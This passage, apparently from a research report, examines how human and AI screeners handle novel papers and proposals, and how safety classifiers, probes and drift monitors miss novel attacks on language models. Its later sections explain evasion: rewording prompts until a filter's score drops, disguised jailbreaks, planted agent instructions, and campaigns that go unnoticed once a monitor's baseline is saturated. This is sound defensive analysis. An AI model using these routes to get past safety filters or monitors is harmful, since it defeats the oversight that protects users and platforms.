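Many first stages use more than one reader, and the rule for combining their opinions can enlarge or shrink a small disadvantage. Suppose that each of three readers approves a good familiar item with probability 0.8 and a good unfamiliar one with probability 0.6. If they decide independently and each approves with probability *p*, all three approve with probability *p*³, and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The last column assumes that each reader approves an undeserving item with probability 0.2:

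| Approvals needed | Good familiar item passes | Good unfamiliar item passes | Undeserving item passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 22% | 1% |
| At least two | 90% | 65% | 10% |
| At least one | 99% | 94% | 49% |

Requiring unanimity widens the 20-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar items to 30 points, while requiring only one supporter narrows it to 6. But the single-supporter rule gives the expert much more to read. In a pool of 1,000 items with 90 good familiar ones and 10 good unfamiliar ones, moving from two supporters to one would save about three more good unfamiliar items and nine more good familiar ones, but the expert would also have to read about 346 more undeserving items.

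If the readers have the same training and the same blind spots, the voting rule matters much less. If they always agree, every rule passes 80% of the good familiar items and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Adding a reader from a different background would then help more than changing the rule.

Funders often average reviewers' scores instead of counting votes. Carson and colleagues argue that averaging works against novel ideas, which are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Scientists themselves preferred projects that divide reviewers, and this preference weakened but persisted as budgets tightened. Carson and colleagues estimate that following this preference in a process like the NIH's would change marginal decisions for 10% of projects. How much this would help novel work is uncertain, since reviewers at *Cell* and in the medical school's grant competition disagreed no more about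 novel work than about other work.

### The same uncertainty in an alarm filter

In an alarm filter, *q* measures how dangerous an item is, and the filter flags items whose scores pass the cut-off. The same formulas apply, but alarm filters usually flag a much smaller share of items than a journal sends to review. Suppose a filter flags 1% of items and discounts uncertain scores. An attack with *q* = 3 is more dangerous than 99.9% of items. The filter catches it 81% of the time if it is familiar and less than 1% of the time if it isn't. The discount pulls an unfamiliar attack's score towards the average, and the average item is harmless, so the attack looks harmless too.

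A filter that takes scores at face value catches 59% of familiar attacks and 53% of unfamiliar ones. But unfamiliar items would make up more than half of its alarms, and most of those alarms would be false. A team with too many alarms to check might discount unfamiliar items, which would bring the filter close to the version that misses almost all new attacks. The case for ranking by the chance of an extreme value is stronger here than at a journal, because a missed attack usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

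The model probably underestimates how often alarm filters miss attacks, because it assumes that errors average zero. Attackers want a low score, whereas authors want a high one, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until an error lowers its score enough to get through. With the original cut-off of 1.5, a face-value filter misses an attack with *q* = 2 on 16% of attempts if it is familiar and 37% if it is unfamiliar. If each rewording gets an independent score, at least one of three versions gets through 40% of the time for the familiar attack and 75% for the unfamiliar one.

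## Do AI screeners misjudge unfamiliar work?

A language model can read a whole submission in minutes, so it needn't judge from the abstract as a hurried editor does. Whether it treats unfamiliar work fairly depends partly on whether the work uses phrasing that was rare in the model's training data or contains an idea that nobody has published. Studies of phrasing suggest that models favour text resembling their training data. Studies of ideas point almost the other way, because models readily label ideas as novel, though they often apply the label to the wrong ones.

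### Unfamiliar wording

A language model reads a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the *n* tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

If every token in a 200-token abstract has a 1-in-10 chance, the abstract's perplexity is 10. If a startling claim lowers the chance of five of those tokens to 1 in 1,000, the perplexity rises to 11.2. If an odd writing style instead lowers every token's chance to 1 in 15, the perplexity rises to 15. Perplexity therefore responds far more to unusual wording than to an unusual idea in ordinary prose.

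*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) investigated whether language models favour low-perplexity text, which is text they can predict easily, more than people do. The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Eight language models judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other chatbot's.

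The team suspected that models favour their own answers because those answers are familiar. They tested this by sorting the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, using the six models for which they could calculate it. Four of the six favoured the more familiar answer more strongly than people did, and for those four it made little difference whether the model had written the answer itself. Several Llama models showed the same tendency. But the team couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they never tested the explanation on the model with the strongest bias. The original eight judges are also long out of date, and the study looked at chatbot answers, without measuring novelty or including a screening decision.

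Language models used as judges often prefer answers in English to answers in other languages, and a more recent test suggests that familiarity, as measured by perplexity, explains only part of this bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The bias remained even when two answers had the same perplexity. When a judge called M-Prometheus-14B compared Chinese and English answers, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. Adjusting a screener's scores for perplexity therefore isn't enough to correct its bias against unfamiliar language.

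Two experiments show that wording also affects scores for whole papers. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. Papers that had averaged 5.69 out of 10 from an AI reviewer averaged 5.94 after the model polished 40% of the text. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 60 conference papers after being given an AI review of each. This cost about 25 cents a paper and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

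The rewriting in the second experiment mostly added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust", but it sometimes added interpretations that the results didn't support. It also made the papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5% more similar to one another. An author can apparently get a better score by writing more like other authors. But neither team measured the papers' perplexity, so we don't know whether familiarity raised the scores.

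It is also unclear how much a model must rewrite a paper to affect an AI reviewer's rating. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by language models gave higher ratings than human reviews, but the difference was not especially large for papers written with a model's help. Ordinary help with writing may change a paper too little to affect its rating.

### Ideas that sound new

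*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tests whether AI judges recognise a new research question. With help from language models, the researchers identified the questions that 746 recent computer-science papers set out to answer. They then gave six models the earlier papers that had inspired each question and had each model propose five questions of its own. Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also scored all the proposals as judges.

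For 50 of the questions, two experts in the field compared the published question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. The experts and the AI judges decided which question was less obvious:

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
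| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Taking the best of five proposals inflated GPT-5.5's score by giving it five chances at a high one. There were also only two experts, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Even so, both experts clearly leaned in the opposite direction from both AI judges.

The experts complained that many of the machine's questions were small variations on one earlier paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected this when asked to score it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3, it rated the published questions 0.47 for staying too close to a single source, and the various models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55. But it evidently gave this flaw little weight when scoring novelty. By a simple measure of textual similarity, the published questions were closer in meaning to the earlier papers than the machine-written ones were, so a filter that equated novelty with distance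 from earlier work would have favoured the machine-written questions, which the experts found more obvious.

This study measured how novel experts and models perceived ideas to be. It didn't test screening decisions or track later outcomes. It shows that AI judges overrate one kind of idea, but not that they give original human work low scores. Still, when a filter can pass only a fixed number of items, overrated ones displace better ones.

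*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) compared an AI judge's novelty scores for research ideas with how similar papers later fared. A Llama model proposed 200 ideas in AI research, half of them after searching papers published before June 2023. A different model, Qwen3-32B, scored the ideas for novelty. Jiang then matched each idea with similar papers from the following 30 months and gave it an impact score based on the citations and venue of its best match, or zero if nothing matched. Among the 100 ideas based on a literature search, those rated more novel tended to have lower impact scores (a correlation of −0.29). Among the other 100, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance.

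An idea for a broad game-theoretic framework to make groups of AI systems behave well scored 8.0 out of 10 overall but matched no later paper. A specific proposal for a more efficient image generator scored 7.33 and closely resembled a later paper with 53 citations. Jiang concludes that the judge rewarded ideas for sounding novel.

That is plausible, but a good judge would get much the same result on this test. An idea that nobody pursued within 30 months gets a zero whether it was worthless or ahead of its time, and an idea unlike anything in the literature is less likely to resemble what the field does next. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. Novel papers often wait years for recognition, so the negative correlation is weak evidence that the judge was wrong about novelty. It does suggest that a high novelty score won't help a funder find ideas that the field will soon take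 up.

### Scores that stay in the middle

Filtering by score requires a cut-off, which is hard to choose when nearly everything gets the same score. For *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in years when its reviewers scored novelty directly. They kept papers on which reviewers roughly agreed and converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models, including GPT-5, then scored 277 of the ideas after reading a summary of each one and the abstracts of related papers.

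The models mostly gave 3s and 4s. None of them gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had found least novel. Five of the seven, including GPT-5, didn't give a 5 to any of the 34 ideas that reviewers had found most novel, so a filter that used any of these five and passed only 5s would have rejected all 34. The models' average error was about one point, and the two best models had an average error of 0.93. Giving every idea a 3 would have produced a smaller average error of 0.86.

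The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. The reasons included most of the reviewers' points about what was new and what wasn't, but the models didn't turn those points into an accurate overall judgement. The reviewers' own scores may explain some of the disagreement, since Liu and Zhai found that novelty scores at ICLR were heavily confounded with general quality.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found the same bunching with a different standard of comparison. They had 26 models propose hypotheses based on the problems in recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate the hypotheses. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Three AI judges followed the same instructions and used the same nine-point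 scale, but their ratings of novelty, feasibility and likely truth never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The AI ratings clustered just above the middle of the scale, and encouraging the judges to give extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

When a scientist had rated one hypothesis as more novel than another, the judge that could search the literature ranked them the same way 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Human reviewers often disagree too. Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agree on which is better 61% of the time.

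Training helped considerably. The team trained a fairly small model on scientists' ratings, and it picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. Language models can therefore do better than the general-purpose judges did, at least at predicting what experts will say.

Experts' tastes are biased too. The scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on how likely they thought it was to be true as on its novelty (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. A filter that learned what scientists would adopt would learn these preferences too.

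### When the instructions change the verdict

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. They paired highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised as original with either poorly rated papers that reviewers had called unoriginal or ideas generated by a language model. They then asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to pick the more novel idea in each pair. These pairs should have been easy, because the papers came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings. As a check, a computer-science professor judged 30 of the pairs that included a machine-generated idea and chose the human idea every time. The strongest AI judge had got most of those 30 wrong.

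One version of the instructions mentioned that reviewers at a leading conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Deleting that sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points on pairs with a machine-generated idea and changed its verdict on 55.8% of those pairs. On pairs of human papers, the same deletion lowered accuracy by only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 but by about 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. A funder could therefore test an AI judge carefully on past proposals, then reword one line of the instructions and end up with a very different filter.

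Giving AI judges related papers to read helped some judges and did little for others. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the extra reading turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one case, the judge had correctly rated as novel an idea that combined two concepts. After reading a paper on each concept, it changed its verdict, calling the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

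We can't estimate how common this mistake is from ten cases chosen because they went wrong. But it would be serious for an admission filter. By the most widely used measures, a paper is novel if it combines familiar parts in a new way, and a judge that checked whether each part had appeared before would find almost any such paper unoriginal.

Giving a judge a newer model and unlimited web search didn't solve the problem either. On a related test, this judge, built on GPT-5.6, scored 11 points below the best simpler judge and cost ten times as much.

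The study measured novelty through reviewers' comments and recorded the AI's verdicts, but those verdicts were not real screening decisions. It also left out everything between the two extremes, so these figures probably overstate how well the judges would do on an ordinary mix of submissions.

### Papers that an AI reviewer kept rejecting

The simulation by Li and colleagues more closely resembles a working admission filter. They took 100 ICLR papers by human authors and had a language model write 100 more on the same topics. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, acted as both the reviewers and the chair, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. A model then revised the rejected papers in response to the AI reviews and resubmitted them, up to five times.

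Every machine-written paper had passed the AI reviewer after two revisions, but 5% of the human-written papers still hadn't passed after five. ICLR's human reviewers had given those papers about 5 out of 10, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the AI reviewer persistently undervalued them. But ICLR had accepted only one of them, so the AI reviewer mostly rejected papers that people had also turned down. It should still worry a journal that the AI reviewer kept rejecting these papers after revisions based on its own advice.

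Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to subject matter and tone. The persistently rejected papers tended to be about bias, risks, attacks on AI systems or the limits of a method. Human-written abstracts with more negative words tended to score lower, but machine-written abstracts with more of these words scored higher, apparently because they discussed the same problems in a more positive tone.

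The study didn't measure novelty, and a paper about risks may be conventional. But Berlin's example of neglected novelty was a negative result that overturns a popular hypothesis, and an AI reviewer with this aversion would presumably treat such a paper badly. In related work, Bao and colleagues found that all the models they tested proposed hypotheses of no effect less often than scientists did.

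In the first round, the AI reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human papers, even though the model that wrote the machine-written papers had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score, they preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33% of the time.

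AI reviewers may also look for different faults than human reviewers do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three models with human reviews from ICLR. The models more often complained that a paper hadn't compared its method with enough existing ones, while people more often raised computational cost. A paper on a new problem may have few existing methods to compare with, so the models' complaint could count most against unfamiliar work, though nobody has tested this.

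AI reviewers' general leniency wouldn't protect novel papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. A journal with a limited number of reviewers would raise its cut-off if scores were inflated, so novel papers would gain only if their scores rose more than those of other papers.

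### Many screeners with the same opinion

Human readers make different mistakes, so a paper that one editor rejects may appeal to the next. AI reviewers seem to differ less. Baumann and colleagues examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detection program had classified as fully AI-generated. On a scale where identical texts score 1, AI reviews of different papers had an average similarity in meaning and language of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. The difference is small, but AI help with some of the other reviews may have narrowed it.

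The difference was larger when the team generated new reviews of 60 papers under controlled conditions:

| Reviews compared | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.553 (Claude), 0.646 (GPT-5.1) |

The second row matters more for unfamiliar work. A reviewer who writes similar things about every paper can't be responding closely to what is unusual about each. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The effect on reviews of the same paper grew when the team looked only at weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries don't fully explain it.

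The AI reviewers' scores also correlated more with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Among 8,015 ICLR papers with both kinds of review, the human scores predicted acceptance better. They ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI scores. This is an imperfect test of who was right, because the people deciding on papers had read the human reviews and may have ignored reviews that sounded like AI.

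Agreement among AI reviewers weakens one of the main protections for unfamiliar papers, the chance to try again elsewhere. Suppose a good but unusual paper has a 30% chance of passing the first stage at each of three journals. If the journals decide independently, it has a 66% chance of passing at least one. If all three use the same model with the same instructions and get the same answer, its chance stays at 30%.

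### AAAI-26: an AI review without a rating

The largest use of AI in peer review so far avoided most of these problems by giving the AI no vote. AAAI-26, a major AI conference, provided an AI review for each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in several steps, which included running code to check calculations and searching the web for earlier work, then criticised and revised its draft review.

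The AI reviews appeared in the first of two phases, alongside at least two human reviews, and contained no score or recommendation. Senior committee members decided which papers went on to the second phase for further human review, and they could read the AI reviews when deciding.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, by the widest margin for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI was more likely to exaggerate minor issues. About 49% of the reviewers and committee members agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper, though it is hard to learn how much people follow a machine's advice by asking them.

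The pilot shows that conferences can produce useful AI reviews on a very large scale. It provides little evidence about novel papers, because the team didn't measure novelty or later success. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether the reviews changed which papers reached the second phase.

Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review, and that conferences rarely disclose such automation.

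### A funder's 959 proposals

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test of an AI screener on real applications. The screening committee of an Indian national funding programme had selected 323 of 959 proposals for peer review and rejected the rest. The researchers then used two automated methods to sort the same proposals by their stated objectives. One was a simple filter that searched for keywords chosen by hand to match the programme's priorities. The other was a language model used to classify whether the objectives fitted the programme's themes.

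| | Keyword filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals kept | 370 (39%) | 244 (25%) |
| Committee's selections kept | 255 of 323 (79%) | 148 of 323 (45.8%) |
| Committee's selections rejected | 68 | 175 |
| Other proposals kept | 115 | 96 |

The language model would have rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to see, partly because it kept 126 fewer proposals than the keyword filter. If it had kept that many more, and the committee had selected the same share of these as of those it did keep (61%), its recall would have risen to about 69%. The keyword filter's recall was 79%, so the model also sorted the proposals less accurately.

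The comparison disadvantaged the language model in other ways. The team deliberately made the screening conservative by adding fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and those rules may account for some of the 175 losses. They don't name the model, so readers can't tell whether a stronger one was available. The keywords were tailored to this programme and might do much worse in another.

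The test also concerned scope, not novelty. The programme was for research on policy rather than technology, and both screening programs had to decide whether a proposal fit. The study counted the committee's choices as the right answers, but the committee was also a first stage, and the study doesn't follow the proposals through peer review. As in Stanford Impact Labs' test, a screening program got no credit for keeping a good proposal that people had overlooked.

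The result still matters for unfamiliar proposals because a novel project may describe its aims in terms that match none of a programme's themes, and both programs judged fit from the objectives alone. The keyword filter had better overall recall, but it would reject such a proposal unless it happened to contain the right words, so it isn't necessarily safer for novel work.

### What a cut-off would do to novel work

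We can estimate how a filter based on such weak scores would behave by using the bell-curve model again. Let *r* be the correlation between the AI's score and a paper's true quality, and let both follow a standard bell curve. If the filter passes scores above *c*, a paper of quality *q* passes with probability

Φ((*rq* − *c*) ÷ √(1 − *r*²)).

The table shows the result for an excellent paper (*q* = 2). Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores, and Bao and colleagues found an upper limit of 0.35. The AI reviewer in *LLM-REVal* reached 0.50, but on a sample that left out papers with middling scores.

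| Correlation with quality | Excellent paper passes if the filter keeps 10% | Excellent paper passes if it keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 16% | 62% |
| 0.35 | 27% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 37% | 88% |

A strict filter would reject most of the excellent papers, whether or not their work was familiar. These figures may be too pessimistic, because human ratings are a noisy measure of quality and an AI's scores could track true quality better than they track one reviewer's opinion. Still, on this evidence, using an AI score to remove the weakest half of submissions would probably do much less harm than using it to choose the top tenth.

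Novel papers would do worse than the table shows if the AI also marked them down for unfamiliar wording. Small differences matter a lot when scores bunch together. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, machine-written papers averaged only 0.28 points more than human papers, yet their acceptance rate was 29 percentage points higher. On a bell curve, that gap in acceptance equals a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations. If unusual wording lowered an excellent paper's score by half a standard deviation, its chance of passing the strict filter at a correlation of 0.35 would fall from 27% to 12%. The author could recover some of this loss by having a model rewrite the paper, but it would then sound more like the others.

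A cut-off on a separate novelty score wouldn't reliably fix the problem. General-purpose judges rarely give the highest scores to the ideas that reviewers find most novel, and they can give high scores to machine-written questions that experts find obvious. They also tend to score near the middle, which would keep the best unfamiliar items below a high cut-off, much as the discounting rule does.

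None of these studies shows that an AI screener rejects novel papers more often than equally good familiar ones. Showing that would require an independent measure of each submission's novelty, the AI's decision, and an expert assessment of both rejected and passed submissions. CRANE's promised reassessment of the proposals in its AI triage could supply the AI's decisions and the expert assessments, so researchers would only need to measure each proposal's novelty. Since these tests, developers have also released stronger models, which may make fewer or different mistakes.

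## Do novel attacks escape the first stage in the same way?

A screener may reject an unfamiliar proposal because it has few of the usual signs of merit. An alarm filter could similarly miss an attack that has few of the usual signs of harm. Both look for features they have learned to recognise, and when an item lacks those features, a journal rejects it by default while a platform lets it through.

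A filter's errors on novel items are easier to measure for attacks than for papers. Researchers can leave one kind of harmful content out of a classifier's training data and then test the classifier on it. They then know which items are new to the classifier and which it should have flagged, but nobody knows as much about the manuscripts a journal rejects.

### How Google screens requests to Gemini

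Platforms and AI developers commonly screen all their traffic with a classifier that needs little compute, check a small part of it with a model that needs more, and leave the remaining hard cases to people. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated part of such a system at Google DeepMind, which looks for requests for help with cyberattacks.

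The first stage is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's *activations*, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Gemini computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt. The probe gives each prompt a score. The cascade lets through prompts that score below a lower threshold and treats those that score above an upper threshold as attacks. A language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest.

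Using the probe and consulting Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt did better than Flash alone. Google has since deployed probes of this kind on Gemini.

Human review has to come last because attacks are so rare. The probe the team selected caught 91% of short, direct attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million prompts the probe would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in 78 would be an attack.

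When setting the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting is reasonable when harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, but it means that a low overall error rate (2.6% for the selected probe) can hide a high miss rate for some kinds of attack.

### Which attacks the probes missed

The team tested the probes on five kinds of attack, three of which were absent from the training data. The table compares the selected probe with an older design and with Flash:

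| Kind of attack | In the probes' training data? | Older probe missed | Selected probe missed | Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | Yes | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Built up over several turns | Yes | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Inside a very long prompt | No | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Using known jailbreaks | No | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Newly disguised by another model | No | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The older probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt, so a short attack in a long document hardly affects the average. If each of an attack's 100 tokens scores +10 and each of the 900,000 tokens around it scores −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The selected probe instead takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which in this example is +10.

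A probe of a third design missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts when it had trained only on short ones, but 1.3% after training on both. The design and the test were the same, so unfamiliarity with long prompts must have caused nearly all of the misses. Training on both cost 22 times as much, but the selected probe did almost as well without it. Better design can therefore make up for a lack of examples of an unfamiliar format, at least when the designers know which format to expect.

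Unfamiliar attacks weren't always harder to catch. The team applied known *jailbreaks*, which alter a prompt to get round a model's safety training, to the same short attacks it had already tested the probes on. The selected probe missed fewer of the altered attacks than of the originals, perhaps because the alterations look suspicious. It did much worse on attacks that another model had newly disguised, and Flash missed a fifth of those. So attacks that look strange may be easier to catch than ones that look ordinary.

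### Wrong without being unsure

A cascade that sends on only doubtful cases can rescue an attack only if the first classifier has doubts about it. Consider a simplified classifier that counts words it has learned to associate with attacks. If a prompt contains *k* such words, its score is

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 − 1.5*k*)).

A prompt with four of these words scores 0.98, and the classifier flags it. A prompt with one gives mixed evidence and scores 0.38, close enough to the midpoint of 0.5 that the cascade sends it to a stronger model. An equally harmful prompt in entirely new words scores 0.12 and passes without that second check, because it contains none of the words that would raise its score.

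*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a real cascade for detecting jailbreak attempts. The cascade first checks each prompt against a list of suspicious patterns, then uses a fast classifier that scores it based on the frequency of words and short strings of characters. If the score is within a margin δ of 0.5, the classifier sends the prompt to a small neural network, Mamba-130M. With δ = 0.15, it passes prompts that score below 0.35, blocks those above 0.65 and sends on the rest.

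To create unfamiliar attacks, the team trained the fast classifier on prompts from four public collections and tested it on prompts from five others. They measured performance by the *F1 score*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if both are high. The team compared two margins:

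| Test prompts | F1 with δ = 0.05 | F1 with δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Familiar collections, with disguised spelling | 0.943 | 0.941 |
| Unfamiliar collections | 0.478 | 0.573 |

Widening the margin noticeably improved results on unfamiliar prompts but barely changed them on familiar ones, and it added 3.5 milliseconds per prompt. Even with the wider margin, the cascade missed most unfamiliar attacks, catching 1,286 of 3,196, a recall of 40%. If precision was about the same with the narrower margin, recall there was about 31%.

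The F1 scores can mislead because 97% of the prompts in the unfamiliar test were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. Recall is more informative here, and the first stages reduced it. Mamba-130M caught 97.5% of the attacks when it judged every prompt, but the cascade that included it caught only 40%. The pattern list, which had settled 18% of the familiar prompts, caught one unfamiliar attack.

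At most 1,910 of the unfamiliar attacks (60%) can have escaped because the fast classifier gave them "safe" verdicts too confident for the cascade to send on. Majhi and colleagues put the figure at 72%, but that is the share the fast classifier wrongly cleared (2,307 attacks), including 397 that Mamba-130M recovered.

Mamba-130M's result may also be inflated. The team used one trained version of it in all three tests, and its training may have included prompts from the "unfamiliar" collections. Such overlap could raise scores substantially. Gemma-2B, another model in the study, had an F1 of 0.795 on the unfamiliar test after training on the four permitted collections, and 0.997 after training on a mixture of all nine. The mixture probably contained many of the test prompts, so the second score partly reflects memorization.

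The team also trained a separate program, using only familiar prompts, to predict when the cascade should send a prompt to the next stage. It sent on only 0.4% of prompts with disguised spelling and did worse on them than a fixed margin (an F1 of 0.31 against 0.39). These scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.94 in the table. The fast classifier may have been trained on disguised examples in one test but not in the other.

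A wider margin can help more when the errors are less extreme. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested a safety judge called Jev on 267 harmful responses from language models. Jev confidently passed 30 of them (11.2%), but it never confidently flagged a harmless response as harmful. Requiring 99% confidence before accepting its verdict cut the confident misses to 1.9%. Adding the widely used classifier Llama-Guard-3 would have helped less, because it missed 15 of the same 30. The study didn't measure how unfamiliar the responses were.

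### New categories of harm

Sometimes the wording of a request is ordinary and only the kind of harm is new. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama-Guard-3 flagged 85% of violations in a curated test, but only 54% of cases where someone had planted instructions for an AI agent in the material it was working on. The false-alarm rates were almost the same, at 9% and 10%. Llama-Guard-3 checks content against a list of harmful categories, which only partly covers planted instructions.

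*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a filter that the security company Sangfor runs in production. The filter let through requests for help with gambling, a topic missing from its training. The requests didn't look hostile in form, so detectors of odd-looking text also missed them.

Sangfor's system therefore looks for conversations with unfamiliar meanings rather than uncertain classifications. It measures how far each conversation is from the training data and keeps those farther away than 99% of the training examples are from the rest. It then groups similar conversations, and the defenders decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise. If ordinary traffic resembled the training data, about 1% would exceed the threshold, or 10,000 conversations in every million. Grouping makes that volume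 manageable for people to review, but a single unusual attack might not form a group.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) look for signs of error in a classifier's activations. They trained one probe to recognise wrong "safe" verdicts and another to recognise wrong "unsafe" verdicts, then reversed any verdict that was more likely wrong than right according to the probe. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier alone had passed. Probes that could use only the classifier's confidence caught fewer in every comparison, by 9 to 49 percentage points, so activations can evidently contain signs of error that confidence doesn't reveal.

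Sandoval and Topcu also used the probes to monitor traffic for new problems. Their monitor tracks how many verdicts the probes flag as doubtful, rather than how often the classifier blocks something, because harm that gets through doesn't change the number of blocks. If the number of doubtful verdicts stays above its usual level, the monitor raises an alarm. People then label a sample of the traffic and retrain the probes.

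One experiment tested the monitor with ten categories of harm that had been left out of the probes' training. In each run, the new category's share of traffic rose gradually from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share reached 11.5%. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic. A standard test for changes in the distribution of scores detected the new attacks in all 100 runs, slightly later but with no false alarms. Monitoring traffic in aggregate can therefore reveal new attacks that are hard to detect individually.

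By the time a typical alarm sounded, about 420 items from the new category would have arrived. At the miss rates that Sandoval and Topcu report, perhaps 40 to 170 harmful ones would have got through. A monitor like this is much better suited to catching a large campaign than one dangerous request. The experiment didn't test a campaign that stayed at a small share of traffic.

The results were less reassuring when one campaign followed another. Sandoval and Topcu ran five such sequences, and after each successful repair they added the latest category to the monitor's picture of normal traffic. Three sequences ended when retraining the probes no longer worked and the classifier needed retraining. The other two ended with campaigns that raised no alarm, one involving material harm and the other fraud. These came fourth and fifth in their sequences, when the monitor's picture of normal traffic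 already included so much harmful material that another category didn't stand out. Traffic was labelled only after an alarm, so nobody could tell from the monitor whether those two campaigns had done any harm.

All of this drift was simulated, and the categories were new to the probes but not necessarily to the classifier, Llama-Guard-3. Real attackers might cause more abrupt changes or much subtler ones.

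### When the reviewer would have missed it too

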